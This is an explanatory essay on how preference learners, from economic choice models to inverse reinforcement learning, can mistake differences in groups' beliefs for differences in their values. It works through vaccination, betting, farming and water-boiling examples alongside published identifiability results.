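# Telling beliefs from values when inferring what groups with different world models want

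## What do a community's choices reveal about its values?

People act on both what they want and what they expect to happen, but an observer usually sees only the action. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind getting wet, or may expect the day to stay dry. Economists have long faced this problem when inferring preferences from purchases, and machine-learning researchers now face it when inferring what people want from the options they pick. Comparing whole communities makes it harder, because their beliefs about the world can differ as much as their values.

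A *world model* is a person's or group's picture of how things are, what causes what, and what would follow from each action. A *belief* is part of a world model, usually expressed as a probability, and can be accurate or inaccurate. A *value* is how much the person or group cares about an outcome, regardless of how likely they think it is. The everyday word "preference" blurs this distinction. Manski (2004) notes in *Measuring Expectations* that decision theorists often use it for preferences over actions, while economists who work with expected utility use it for preferences over outcomes. A community can prefer to refuse a vaccine (an action) and still care about disease (an outcome).

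### Three communities and one vaccine

Suppose a health ministry offers a vaccination programme to three communities. Joining places a burden of c on a community, combining fees, lost working days and sore arms in one unit. A community values protection from an outbreak at b, in the same unit, and thinks an outbreak will occur with probability p. Assume for now that the vaccine works perfectly, and treat each community as a single decision-maker.

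The usual model of such a decision is *subjective expected utility*. For each option, a person multiplies the subjective probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of what the option yields in that state, then adds the results and ranks the options by their totals. These utilities make up the person's *utility function*, which represents their values. Here there are two states, outbreak and no outbreak. Refusing yields −b in an outbreak and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is −p × b. Accepting yields −c either way, so the community accepts when p × b is greater than c.

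Community A puts the probability of an outbreak at 0.5 and values protection at 10. Community B also values protection at 10 but puts the probability at only 0.1. Community C shares B's belief but values protection at 50. If protection costs 2, A and C both accept it, because its expected value is 5 for each of them (0.5 × 10 for A and 0.1 × 50 for C). B refuses it because its expected value is only 1 (0.1 × 10).

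One decision at one price is thin evidence, so let the ministry vary the cost and record every answer. It will find the highest cost each community accepts: 5 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. That ceiling is the product of p and b, and however many prices the ministry tries, it learns nothing more. The records of A and C are identical although C cares five times as much about protection. (Richer kinds of choice data run into a more general version of the same obstacle.)

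| Community | Believed probability, p | Value of protection, b | Highest cost accepted, p × b | b inferred if the learner assumes p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 10 |

Even b partly reflects a community's wealth. It measures how much weight the community gives protection relative to cost, so a poor community, which is hurt more by losing a day's work, will have a lower b even if it cares just as much about its children's health.

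### What a preference learner concludes

A *preference learner* is any procedure, statistical or AI, that infers what people value from their choices, ratings or demonstrations. A prominent family of these procedures in machine learning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how the person plans and how the world responds. "Reward" is the machine-learning word for what economists call utility. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery.

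Beliefs come in through "how the world responds." *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a simulated walker who takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. The walker may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop had closed. Both explanations fit the same steps, but they imply different things about what the walker likes to eat.

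To infer values from the ministry's ceilings, a learner has to assume some p. According to Manski, the prevailing practice among economists was to assume that people hold objectively correct expectations, known as rational expectations. Rawat and Rust call this "a strong identifying assumption". A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would pin it down, up to harmless rescaling. An *identifying assumption* is a premise, not itself shown by the data, that makes a quantity identifiable. Assuming rational expectations implies that communities facing the same risk have the same expectations about it, since all their expectations are correct.

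Suppose a learner takes 0.5 to be the correct probability and assumes that everyone else does too. It divides each ceiling by 0.5 and gets 10 for A, 2 for B and 10 for C. The figure for A is right, but those for B and C are each a fifth of the true value. The learner infers that B cares much less about protection than A does, mistaking a factual disagreement for one about values. A and B care equally and disagree only about how likely an outbreak is. The learner also misses a real disagreement about values between A and C. C values protection five times as much as A does but thinks an outbreak is less likely, so their ceilings are the same.

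The size of the error follows a simple rule. The learner observes true p times true b and divides by the p it has assumed, so

inferred b = true b × true p ÷ assumed p,

where "true p" means the probability the community really holds, whether or not that probability is accurate.

A learner that knows the real chance of an outbreak can still compare the communities' values wrongly if it doesn't know what each community believes that chance to be. Suppose the real chance is 0.1, and the learner knows this and assumes everyone else does too. It now infers 50 for A, 10 for B and 50 for C. The values for B and C are right and A's is five times too high, but the comparisons are as wrong as before, since A and B still seem to differ and A and C still seem alike. The learner would get the same ratios from any single p it ascribed to all three communities, because it would divide every ceiling by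 the same number.

The ministry could not find the mistake in its records, because the learner's account fits every answer. The learner's predictions fail only when beliefs change. If an outbreak in a neighbouring district convinces all three communities that p is 0.5, their ceilings become 5, 5 and 25. The learner had already ascribed 0.5 to all of them, so it predicts that the ceilings will stay at 5, 1 and 5. A ministry that trusted it might have spent its budget urging parents in B to care more about their children, when the problem was that those parents had not heard about the outbreak.

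Economists have made errors of this form with real data, or at least have had no way to show that they avoided them. Studies of schooling try to infer from enrolment how much young people care about the earnings that schooling brings. Some researchers assumed that young people consider their own ability when they forecast those earnings, and others assumed that they do not. Manski used a simple model to show that if young people in fact ignore ability, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they are unconcerned with the returns to schooling. As with community B, the researcher would be attributing to values a choice that is explained by beliefs.

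His other example involves the same kind of mistake as the one about C. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that a taste for fairness is widespread. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who combine two utility functions (own payoff only, or equal concern for both players) with three sets of beliefs about which offers responders will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. Two of these care only about their own payoff and offer half because they expect lower offers to be rejected too often. An experimenter who sees only the even split cannot tell them from the fair-minded proposers.

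### When communities disagree about more than one number

The world models of communities A, B and C differ only in one probability, p. If the ministry asked each community for its p and got honest answers, it could divide each community's ceiling by its p to recover its values. This is not enough when communities have *structurally different* world models. They may then disagree about what causes outbreaks, what the vaccine would do, or what sorts of things exist, and the formula p × b has no terms for these disagreements.

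Take a difference over consequences. Community D agrees with A that p is 0.5 and b is 10, but it thinks the vaccine has only one chance in five of working. Its ceiling is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10, which is 1, the same as B's. A ministry that had carefully measured D's p would still infer a b of 2, because it asked about outbreaks and the disagreement is about vaccines. Doubts like D's are common among real refusers. In the survey that *Temporal Dynamics of Vaccine Uptake* reports, people who thought infection likely tended to take a vaccine earlier, with a correlation of 0.415. But more than three quarters of the group that came last or refused believed that infection after vaccination was still likely, and cited this as a main reason for rejecting the vaccine. (These are correlations, and people may also adjust their stated beliefs to fit a decision they have already made.)

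The learner can also go wrong by leaving a consequence out of its model. Community E agrees with A on p and b, but expects vaccination itself to bring a misfortune that it would give up 6 to avoid. Its ceiling is 5 − 6 = −1, so it refuses the vaccine even when it is free and would join only if someone paid it. A learner that still uses p × b and assumes p = 0.5 infers that b is −2, meaning that E wants the outbreak. Changing p cannot fix this, because with b at 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives a ceiling of zero or more.

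Community E has a rough counterpart in Gujarat, in western India, where low-caste communities worship the goddess Hadkai Mata as the Mother of Rabies. Nadal, Hampson and colleagues (2022), in *Where Rabies Is Not a Disease*, interviewed healers and caretakers at 31 of her temples. When asked why dogs bite people, 84% gave an answer involving the goddess. In that account, she punishes wrongdoers by enraging a dog, which makes it rabid, and sending it to bite them. One respondent said she could start rabies in a person without any bite. Some interviewees were reluctant about mass dog vaccination because they saw it as interfering with her control of the dogs.

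In this world model, unlike the epidemiologist's, there is a deity, misconduct causes infection, and vaccination interferes with the deity. A learner that knew only about viral transmission would have to attribute the reluctance to a low value on human life. Yet these people treat bite victims and say they do so for free. Nadal and colleagues found that they did not oppose standard medical treatment after a bite as such, though patients often delayed it to seek the goddess's help first. Their values may also differ, for example in a greater readiness to see wrongdoers punished, but the reluctance alone does not show whether they do.

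The history of smallpox vaccination in India presents the same problem. *Developments and Trends of Immunization in India* attributes the public's slight interest after the vaccine arrived in 1802 to a fee and to beliefs that immunisation was a punishment and that sickness came from a goddess's wrath. The fee belongs in c and the beliefs in the world model, but attendance records alone would not have distinguished them.

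However, groups that believe in different entities sometimes make the same choice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new "Corona goddesses" appeared in India. *Can Self-Administered Rapid Antigen Tests (RATs) Help Rural India?* reports that goddess worship in the villages studied coexisted easily with demand for scientific treatment, though an outsider might have taken it for hostility to medicine. So an observer cannot infer a world model from a choice either, because villagers who ask for a test may hold only the scientific account of disease or may combine it with belief in a goddess.

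A stock philosophical example of a disagreement about entities appears in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels and Rachels, 2019), which imagines a poor society that will not eat cows even when food is short. Its members believe that human souls pass into cows after death. An observer who did not know this might think they valued human welfare less than their neighbours do. Both societies agree that one should not eat one's grandmother, but they disagree about whether a cow might be one's grandmother. "We differ in our beliefs, not in our values", Rachels and Rachels write. The example is invented and includes the explanation, whereas an observer of a real society would at first know only that its members do not eat cows.

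### Why the distinction matters for AI alignment

A common way to align AI systems with what people want is to show a person pairs of short stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a simple case where this goes wrong. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore approves of moves to the left. A learning algorithm that uses the true layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that the left side of the grid is itself rewarding. A robot trained on that reward would seek out the left side, which the person valued only as a route to the treasure.

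Researchers have also proposed such learners for public decisions. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) describes AI agents that estimate participants' value preferences from their choices and the reasons they give. The choices and reasons can conflict, and one explanation the paper offers is that participants hold different assumptions about which values drive a given choice. Reasons are useful extra evidence here because Community B, if asked, would presumably say that it does not expect an outbreak.

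Even a learner that correctly separated beliefs from values would still have to decide how to treat values that rest on false beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health, or instead serve what they would want if they knew better. The paper leaves the question open. The question cannot arise for a system that has recorded "values smoking" with no separate entry for the belief.

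The same gap affects a larger argument over whether human groups would want the same things if they shared the facts. Claims on either side need evidence about values, but most of the available evidence is about choices. Koşar and O'Dea observe that economists have almost always estimated their models of decision-making from choice data, although a growing literature adds data on what people expect. Someone who compared the three communities' choices at a cost of 2 would wrongly conclude that A and C share values and that B is the dissenter.

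## Can choices alone separate beliefs from values?

The ministry in the vaccination example learned only the highest cost each community would accept. With richer records, an observer could see how people bet on many events, make decisions that play out over years, or act in every situation they might ever face. Economists and machine-learning researchers have proved that even unlimited records of these kinds would not fully separate beliefs from values, though the reasons and the degree of ambiguity differ from one kind of record to another.

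### Bets on events that matter to the bettor

In subjective expected utility, write μ(s) for the probability a person gives to state s, and u(s, x) for the utility of receiving x in that state. Putting s inside the utility allows for *state-dependent utility*: the same 100 dollars may be worth more to a farmer in a drought than in a good year. An option f pays f(s) if state s occurs, and its expected utility is the sum, over all states, of

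μ(s) × u(s, f(s)).

Now pick any other probabilities μ′ that give some chance to the same states, and define a new utility

u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × μ(s) ÷ μ′(s).

Multiplying u′(s, x) by μ′(s) gives μ(s) × u(s, x), so every option has the same total as before. A person with belief μ′ and utility u′ therefore makes the same choices as a person with belief μ and utility u. An observer who knew how someone would choose between every possible pair of options still couldn't tell the two apart. For example, a farmer who pays a lot for drought insurance may expect a drought, or may expect to need the money badly if one comes.

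Because the multiplier is always positive, the observer does learn how the farmer ranks prizes within a drought and within a good year. But the observer can't tell from her choices how much a gain in one state matters to her compared with a gain in the other.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms gave the model its standard form, closed the gap by requiring that the same prize be worth the same in every state. We can then infer a person's probabilities from their bets. Someone who would rather win 100 dollars if it rains than 100 dollars if it stays dry must think rain more likely, because the prizes are equally good. In the algebra above, the multiplier must now be the same in every state. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and μ′ equals μ.

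But Savage's condition can identify the wrong belief. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, imagines a wife who privately gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovering. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together. An insurer offers a policy that pays 100,000 dollars if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most 10,000 for it. An economist who applies Savage's condition concludes that she puts the chance of paralysis at 10%, when she actually puts it at 90%. Her choices fit her real belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers. Paying her for an accurate forecast would not reveal that belief either. Under a standard scheme, in which the payment shrinks with the square of her error, she would do best to report a 90% chance of recovery, because she would then be paid more if he recovers,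 when money is worth more to her.

Robert Aumann put a case of this kind to Savage in letters that Jacques Drèze later published. Savage, as Tsakas quotes him, granted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some decision theorists deny that there is a problem. They argue that every pair of belief and utility that fits the bets predicts the same bets, so one may as well choose the convenient pair. Tsakas replies that people use beliefs for other purposes. If the husband's employer will renew his contract only when the chance of recovery is above 80%, and infers that chance from the wife's bets, the employer makes a bad decision. The convenient pair is even less useful for comparing groups, because a claim that two groups share values is a claim about u, which the rescaling changes.

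Tsakas's own proposal is to have the wife bet on something else, a *proxy*. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, and the wife knows the odds but not which pill he received. She bets on whether he got the placebo, first supposing that he recovers and then that he doesn't. Each supposition fixes his health, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever pill he took, and the factor of 81 cancels.

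Say these bets reveal probabilities of 12.5% (if he recovers) and 75% (if he doesn't). Her overall probability of a placebo is 50%, so the probability x that she gives to recovery, with the trial under way, must satisfy

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5,

which makes x equal to 0.4. The probability that he both gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo. A placebo changes nothing, so this was also her belief before the trial.

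A forecast that may have come from an expert or a charlatan, with known odds, can replace the trial. In every version, the bettor must have no stake in the proxy once the state is known, and Tsakas concedes that betting data cannot test this. The advantage over Savage's condition is that the analyst chooses the proxy after seeing the problem and can look for one that nobody would care about. The bettor must also accept the stated odds and agree that one outcome of the proxy carries no information, which groups with structurally different world models might not do. For example, someone who believes that joining a trial offends a deity would not regard the placebo as neutral.

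Even if an analyst knows the wife's belief about whether her husband will recover, her bets show only what money is worth to her in each state. They don't show how much she wants him to recover, because no bet changes whether he does. The analyst could add any constant to her utility in one state without changing any of her predicted choices. Tsakas treats the higher worth of money in a state as a preference for that state. That reading is doubtful, because a wife who needed money for nursing care would value a dollar more if her husband stayed paralysed, but she would hardly hope for that.

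### Decisions that lead to other decisions

A farmer who sows seed she could eat does so to get a harvest later. Inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice, model this kind of behaviour, where each action affects the situation the person will face next.

Let r(s, a) be the reward of taking action a in state s. Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability the person gives to being in state s′ afterwards, and let β, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much she discounts the future. If V(s) is the value of being in state s from then on, the value of an action is

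Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

with the sum taken over next states.

People in the same observed situation don't all act alike, so these models make choices probabilistic. Under the *softmax* rule, the probability π(a|s) of an action is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all available actions. (A further parameter sets how noisy the choices are; here it is 1.) Economists derive the rule from passing likes and dislikes that the person feels and the observer can't see. Machine-learning researchers derive it from a bonus for varied behaviour. Rawat and Rust show that both routes lead to the same *soft Bellman equation* for V:

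V(s) = log Σ exp[ r(s, a) + β Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions.

Suppose an observer knows π perfectly and proposes that the person's reward is r̂(s, a) = log π(a|s). To see how someone with that reward would behave, try V = 0 in every state. The term containing T vanishes, whatever T is, and the right-hand side becomes log Σ exp[log π(a|s)] = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0. So V = 0 is the equation's only solution. Then Q(s, a) = log π(a|s), and the softmax rule returns π(a|s).

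The proposed reward thus reproduces the behaviour exactly for any T, so the observer can attribute to the person any belief about how the world responds.

In an invented example, eating the seed is worth 1 to the farmer, sowing is worth 0 in itself, and a harvest is worth 4 after discounting. She thinks sowing brings a harvest with probability 0.6. Sowing is then worth 2.4, which is 1.4 more than eating, so under the softmax rule she sows about 80% of the time. The observer's reward is −0.22 for sowing, −1.62 for eating and 0 for the harvest. Under this reward, she sows because she likes sowing and doesn't care whether anything grows. Less peculiar explanations fit her choices equally well. For example, she may think a harvest is 90% likely and value it at only 2.67.

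As in the vaccination example, the accounts predict different choices when beliefs change. If a drought forecast lowers her estimated probability of a harvest from 0.6 to 0.1, the real farmer sows about 35% of the time, while the imaginary farmer who loves sowing still sows 80% of the time.

Rearranging the equations shows where her beliefs went:

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + β Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

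The right side contains her real reward, her real beliefs and her real valuation of each state. The observer's reward is her true reward plus the change in prospects that she expected the action to bring, so it depends on her world model as well as her values. Practical systems can unintentionally do something similar. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many methods tacitly assume a person who doesn't look ahead, because they make the probability of an action depend only on its immediate reward.

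Econometricians often assume rational expectations partly because there are otherwise too many unknowns for behaviour to determine. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, but Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, 300 of them beliefs. Under rational expectations, people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so an econometrician can estimate all 300 from records of what followed each action. Researchers can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what the servers believed about where to aim.

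Correct beliefs still don't finish the job. Give each state s an arbitrary number h(s), and replace r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β Σ T(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The extra terms reward the person for moving towards states with a high h and penalise her for leaving them, so over time they cancel and her behaviour stays the same. In the farmer's case, an observer who knows that she puts the chance of a harvest at 0.6 can infer only that the reward of sowing relative to eating, plus 0.6 times the value of a harvest, equals 1.4. The true values (−1 and 4) satisfy this equation, but so do 0.8 and 1.

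The usual remedy is an *anchor*, an action in each state whose reward the econometrician claims to know already. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor fits behaviour perfectly and still gets the rewards wrong. In the vaccination example, knowing p was enough only because the ministry set the cost itself and could use it as an anchor.

### People who may not be rational

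So far the observer has known how the person's beliefs and values lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* P, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy, a rule giving one action for each state. The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as skill, haste, bias and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the causes of irrational behaviour, and since they describe the environment as it really is, a person's mistaken world model can only be part of the planner.

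A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if P(R) = π. Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the one into the other. The proof takes a line: let P be the planner that returns π whatever reward it is given. A complete record of behaviour therefore excludes no reward function at all. Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

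- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and does π regardless.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This person wants only to do what she does, like the imaginary lover of sowing.
- An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. Here the person dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst action available.

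Any pair of planner P and reward function R that produces the observed policy π, including the true pair, has an opposite that produces the same policy. If −P is the planner that treats each reward function as P would treat its negative, so that −P(R) = P(−R), then −P(−R) = P(R) = π. For example, if the observed choices fit a person who seeks health, they also fit a person who seeks illness and chooses wrongly every time.

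Being unable to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour is dangerous for an AI system that acts on their behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The bound is on *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the system follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. To see why, take the reward function with the widest gap, G, between the best and the worst policy. If the system falls short of the best by d, it is G − d above the worst. Under the opposite reward function, the best and worst policies swap, so the system falls short by G − d. At least one of d and G − d is half of G or more, and the system cannot rule out that much regret because the person's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions.

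Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to its reward function yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs add only a few lines of code to π, so they are close to the minimum. A pair that people would find sensible probably needs more code, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity is not enough to distinguish a reward function from its negative.

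One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character name "0". Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to languages in which basic operations, such as flipping a sign, are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The objection is little help in practice, since a designer would have to know the true pair before giving it the short name. The claim that sensible pairs are complex is more open to doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, with qualitative arguments, whereas they prove the results about degenerate and opposite pairs for the languages they allow.

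Another fair objection is that "any planner" includes planners nobody would attribute to a human being. If an observer assumes that people don't pursue their goals backwards, the opposite pair is ruled out and the result is much less striking. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that the observer should do something like this. But they argue that the exclusion is a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that observation alone cannot supply it.

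Their own poker example suggests that a modest exclusion would leave beliefs and values as hard to separate as before. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand of Bob's would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but Alice is rational under either. An observer who allowed only planners that act optimally given some belief would still be unable to choose between these explanations, just as the observer of the farmer could explain the same choice by assuming a likelier but less valuable harvest.

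Watching Alice for longer could show what she does after a glimpse of Bob's cards or what she tells her friends. In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argued that this extra behaviour settles what she wants only because people interpret each other using many shared assumptions, such as that drink impairs judgement. Without those assumptions, he argued, an Alice who wants Bob could still act in every situation exactly like one who wants money. He called the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposed that researchers extract the shared assumptions and build them into learning systems. A commenter objected that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the values. Armstrong conceded this, but did not think either task hopeless.

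His optimism depends on people making much the same assumptions about each other, which is less likely across communities than within one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A learner whose model of a reasonable person came from one community could mistake another community's ordinary behaviour for error, or its errors for preferences.

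### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The other two results assume that the observer knows much more than Armstrong and Mindermann's result does. Rescaling a bettor's utility never turns a liked prize into a disliked one. The farmer's observer can misjudge what she believes and what she wants, but knows how she combines them. Both cases therefore take less to repair.

If an observer knows a group's beliefs, the group's bets are enough to recover what a prize is worth to it in each state. For sequences of decisions, the observer also needs an anchor. A weaker assumption is that two groups share the same beliefs about the states they bet on, even if the observer doesn't know those beliefs. The unknown probabilities then cancel when the observer divides one group's figures by the other's. The result shows which group puts relatively more weight on money in a drought, but not how likely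 either group thinks a drought is.

An alternative to the anchor is to observe the same person somewhere else. Suppose the farmer moves to a drier valley, where sowing brings a harvest with probability 0.1, and she knows it. She now sows 35% of the time, which under the softmax rule means that sowing is worth 0.6 less to her than eating. The observer has two equations:

- reward of sowing over eating + 0.6 × value of harvest = 1.4
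- reward of sowing over eating + 0.1 × value of harvest = −0.6

Subtracting them gives a harvest worth 4, and then a reward of −1 for sowing over eating, which are the true values.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. They first show that the rewards compatible with one observed policy are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v assigns any number at all to each state. Setting v to zero gives the log π reward from before. Now take two policies, from agents with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Writing the formula for each agent and setting the two equal gives one linear equation for every combination of state and action. The policies and transition probabilities are known, so the only unknowns are the two versions of v. If the environments differ enough, the equations fix at least one version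 up to a constant, and that fixes the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for "differ enough". The equations form a matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent rows) is one less than twice the number of states. They warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank, so this simple test may mislead when those probabilities are estimates.

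They also show that some quantities cannot be inferred from choices in any number of environments. Suppose the situation includes something nobody can affect, such as the weather. An observer can add any liking for rain to the farmer's reward without changing what she should do, because nothing she does makes rain more likely. Her choices therefore never reveal how she feels about rain in itself, just as the wife's bets never revealed how much she wanted her husband to recover. This does no harm while nobody can affect the weather, but it would matter for a system that could affect things the people it learned from could not.

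These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because they all assume that the observer knows how the person plans. Under that assumption, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had already shown that an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a few to infer what a person wants. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, the actions in a second environment can also be explained by changing the assumed planner instead of the assumed values.

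| Identifying assumption | What it lets an observer recover | How it can fail when comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| A prize is worth the same in every state (Savage) | Beliefs, from bets | A group has a stake in the event |
| The bettor has no stake in the proxy once the state is known (Tsakas) | Beliefs, then the worth of money in each state | A group rejects the stated odds, or thinks the neutral outcome matters |
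| Beliefs are correct | Beliefs, from records of what followed each action | Groups that disagree about the facts cannot all be right |
| Rewards are known | Beliefs, if their form is simple enough | It presupposes the groups' values |
| Beliefs are known, and so is the reward of one action in each state | All other rewards | The known action means something different to one group |
| Groups share beliefs | Relative differences in their utilities, from bets | It rules out factual disagreement |
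| The same reward operates in two sufficiently different environments, with beliefs known | The reward, up to a constant | With one group in each environment, it presupposes shared values |
| Only certain planners are possible | Depends on which planners remain | Groups differ over what is reasonable |

### Two groups in place of two environments

In the proof by Cao and colleagues, T matters only because the agents plan with it, so it could stand for what people believe about the world, even where they are wrong. Observing two groups who live in the same place but disagree about it might then serve the same purpose as observing one person in two places. This is an inference from the theorem, which concerns agents whose environments really differ.

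Suppose surveys of two villages in the same valley show that people in the first think sowing brings a harvest with probability 0.6, while people in the second think the probability is 0.1. The first village sows 80% of the time and the second 35%. These are the farmer's numbers again, and the same two equations give a harvest worth 4 and a reward of −1 for sowing over eating, provided both villages have the same rewards. That assumption was plausible for the farmer, because she was one person who had moved house, but whether the two villages have the same rewards is the open question here. The second village might value a harvest at only 2 and mind sowing a little less (−0.8), and it would still sow 35% of the time. Anyone who claims that the villages would want the same things if they shared the facts has to show that their values match, and this calculation can't show that because it assumes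 it.

The data could still count against the claim that the groups share the same rewards. By the theorem, a reward common to both agents either doesn't exist or is identifiable up to a constant. Suppose a third village puts the probability of a harvest at 0.35. If it has the same rewards as the others, it should sow about 60% of the time. If it sows 90% of the time, no single set of rewards fits all three villages. In larger problems, two groups may be enough to test this. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations and only 20 unknowns, so most pairs of policies have no common reward.

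A failed test wouldn't by itself show that values differ, because the surveys may have measured beliefs badly or the softmax rule may not describe how the villagers choose. If the third village did sow 60% of the time, that would be some evidence for shared values, because the prediction could have been wrong. But each village's behaviour would still fit other rewards that its neighbours don't share.

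## How do preference learners read factual disagreement as value disagreement?

Many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same choices, so a preference learner has to pick one. It often does this by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs, or by leaving beliefs out. Differences in what groups believe then show up as differences in their estimated values.

### One world model for every group

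Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how the world responds to each action, and the easiest course with several groups is to use one model for all of them. Let T_g be the transition probabilities that group g believes, and T̂ the ones that the learner assumes. In the notation used for the farmer, the group's value for an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ T_g(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Under the softmax rule, a learner that knows the group's V can work out Q from its choices. It then subtracts what it thinks the action's prospects are worth, and takes the remainder to be reward:

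r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β Σ T̂(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + β [ Σ T_g(s′|s, a) V(s′) − Σ T̂(s′|s, a) V(s′) ].

So the inferred reward is the true reward plus the discount factor times a *belief gap*, which is what the group expects the next state to be worth minus what the learner thinks the group should expect. The gap is zero when the group and the learner agree about an action's consequences. When they disagree, the same difference in probability produces a larger gap if the possible states differ more in value. The learner therefore makes its largest errors about the things people care about most, such as illness and ruin.

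In an invented example, two villages draw water from the same river. A household can boil its water, which has a reward of −1 because of the fuel and trouble, or drink it raw, which has a reward of 0. Being ill tomorrow has a reward of −10, being well has a reward of 0, and β is 0.9. Both villages have these same rewards, and both think boiled water is safe. But the first village believes that raw water causes illness with probability 0.3, and the second believes the probability is 0.05.

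In the first village, raw water is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × (−10) = −2.7 and boiling is worth −1, so under the softmax rule households boil their water about 85% of the time. In the second, raw water is worth −0.45, so households boil their water about 37% of the time.

If the learner instead assumes that everyone believes the true risk, 0.3, it gets the first village right. The second village expects tomorrow to be worth −0.5 after drinking raw water, but the learner calculates −3. Because of this belief gap of 2.5, the learner infers that these households get a reward of 2.25 from drinking raw water, when their actual reward is 0.

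A different learner might take the rewards of the two actions as known and solve for how much the villagers dislike illness. For the second village, it would get 1.67 instead of the true value of 10. The estimate is a sixth of the true value because the villagers' believed probability of illness, 0.05, is a sixth of the 0.3 the learner assumes. The vaccination example followed the same rule. The researcher's choice of what to hold fixed determines whether the villagers appear to love raw water or to care little about their health. Hiring experiments show the same error where employers' beliefs about applicants affect whom they choose.

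An assistant that acted on the first learner's estimate would repeat the village's mistake. Using the true risk of 0.3, it would value raw water at 2.25 − 2.7 = −0.45, which is better than −1, so it would leave the water unboiled. With the villagers' true rewards and the same risk, it would boil the water. The mistake does not depend on these particular numbers, because the learner fitted r̂ so that r̂ plus the assumed prospects would equal the villagers' own estimate of each action, which includes their factual error.

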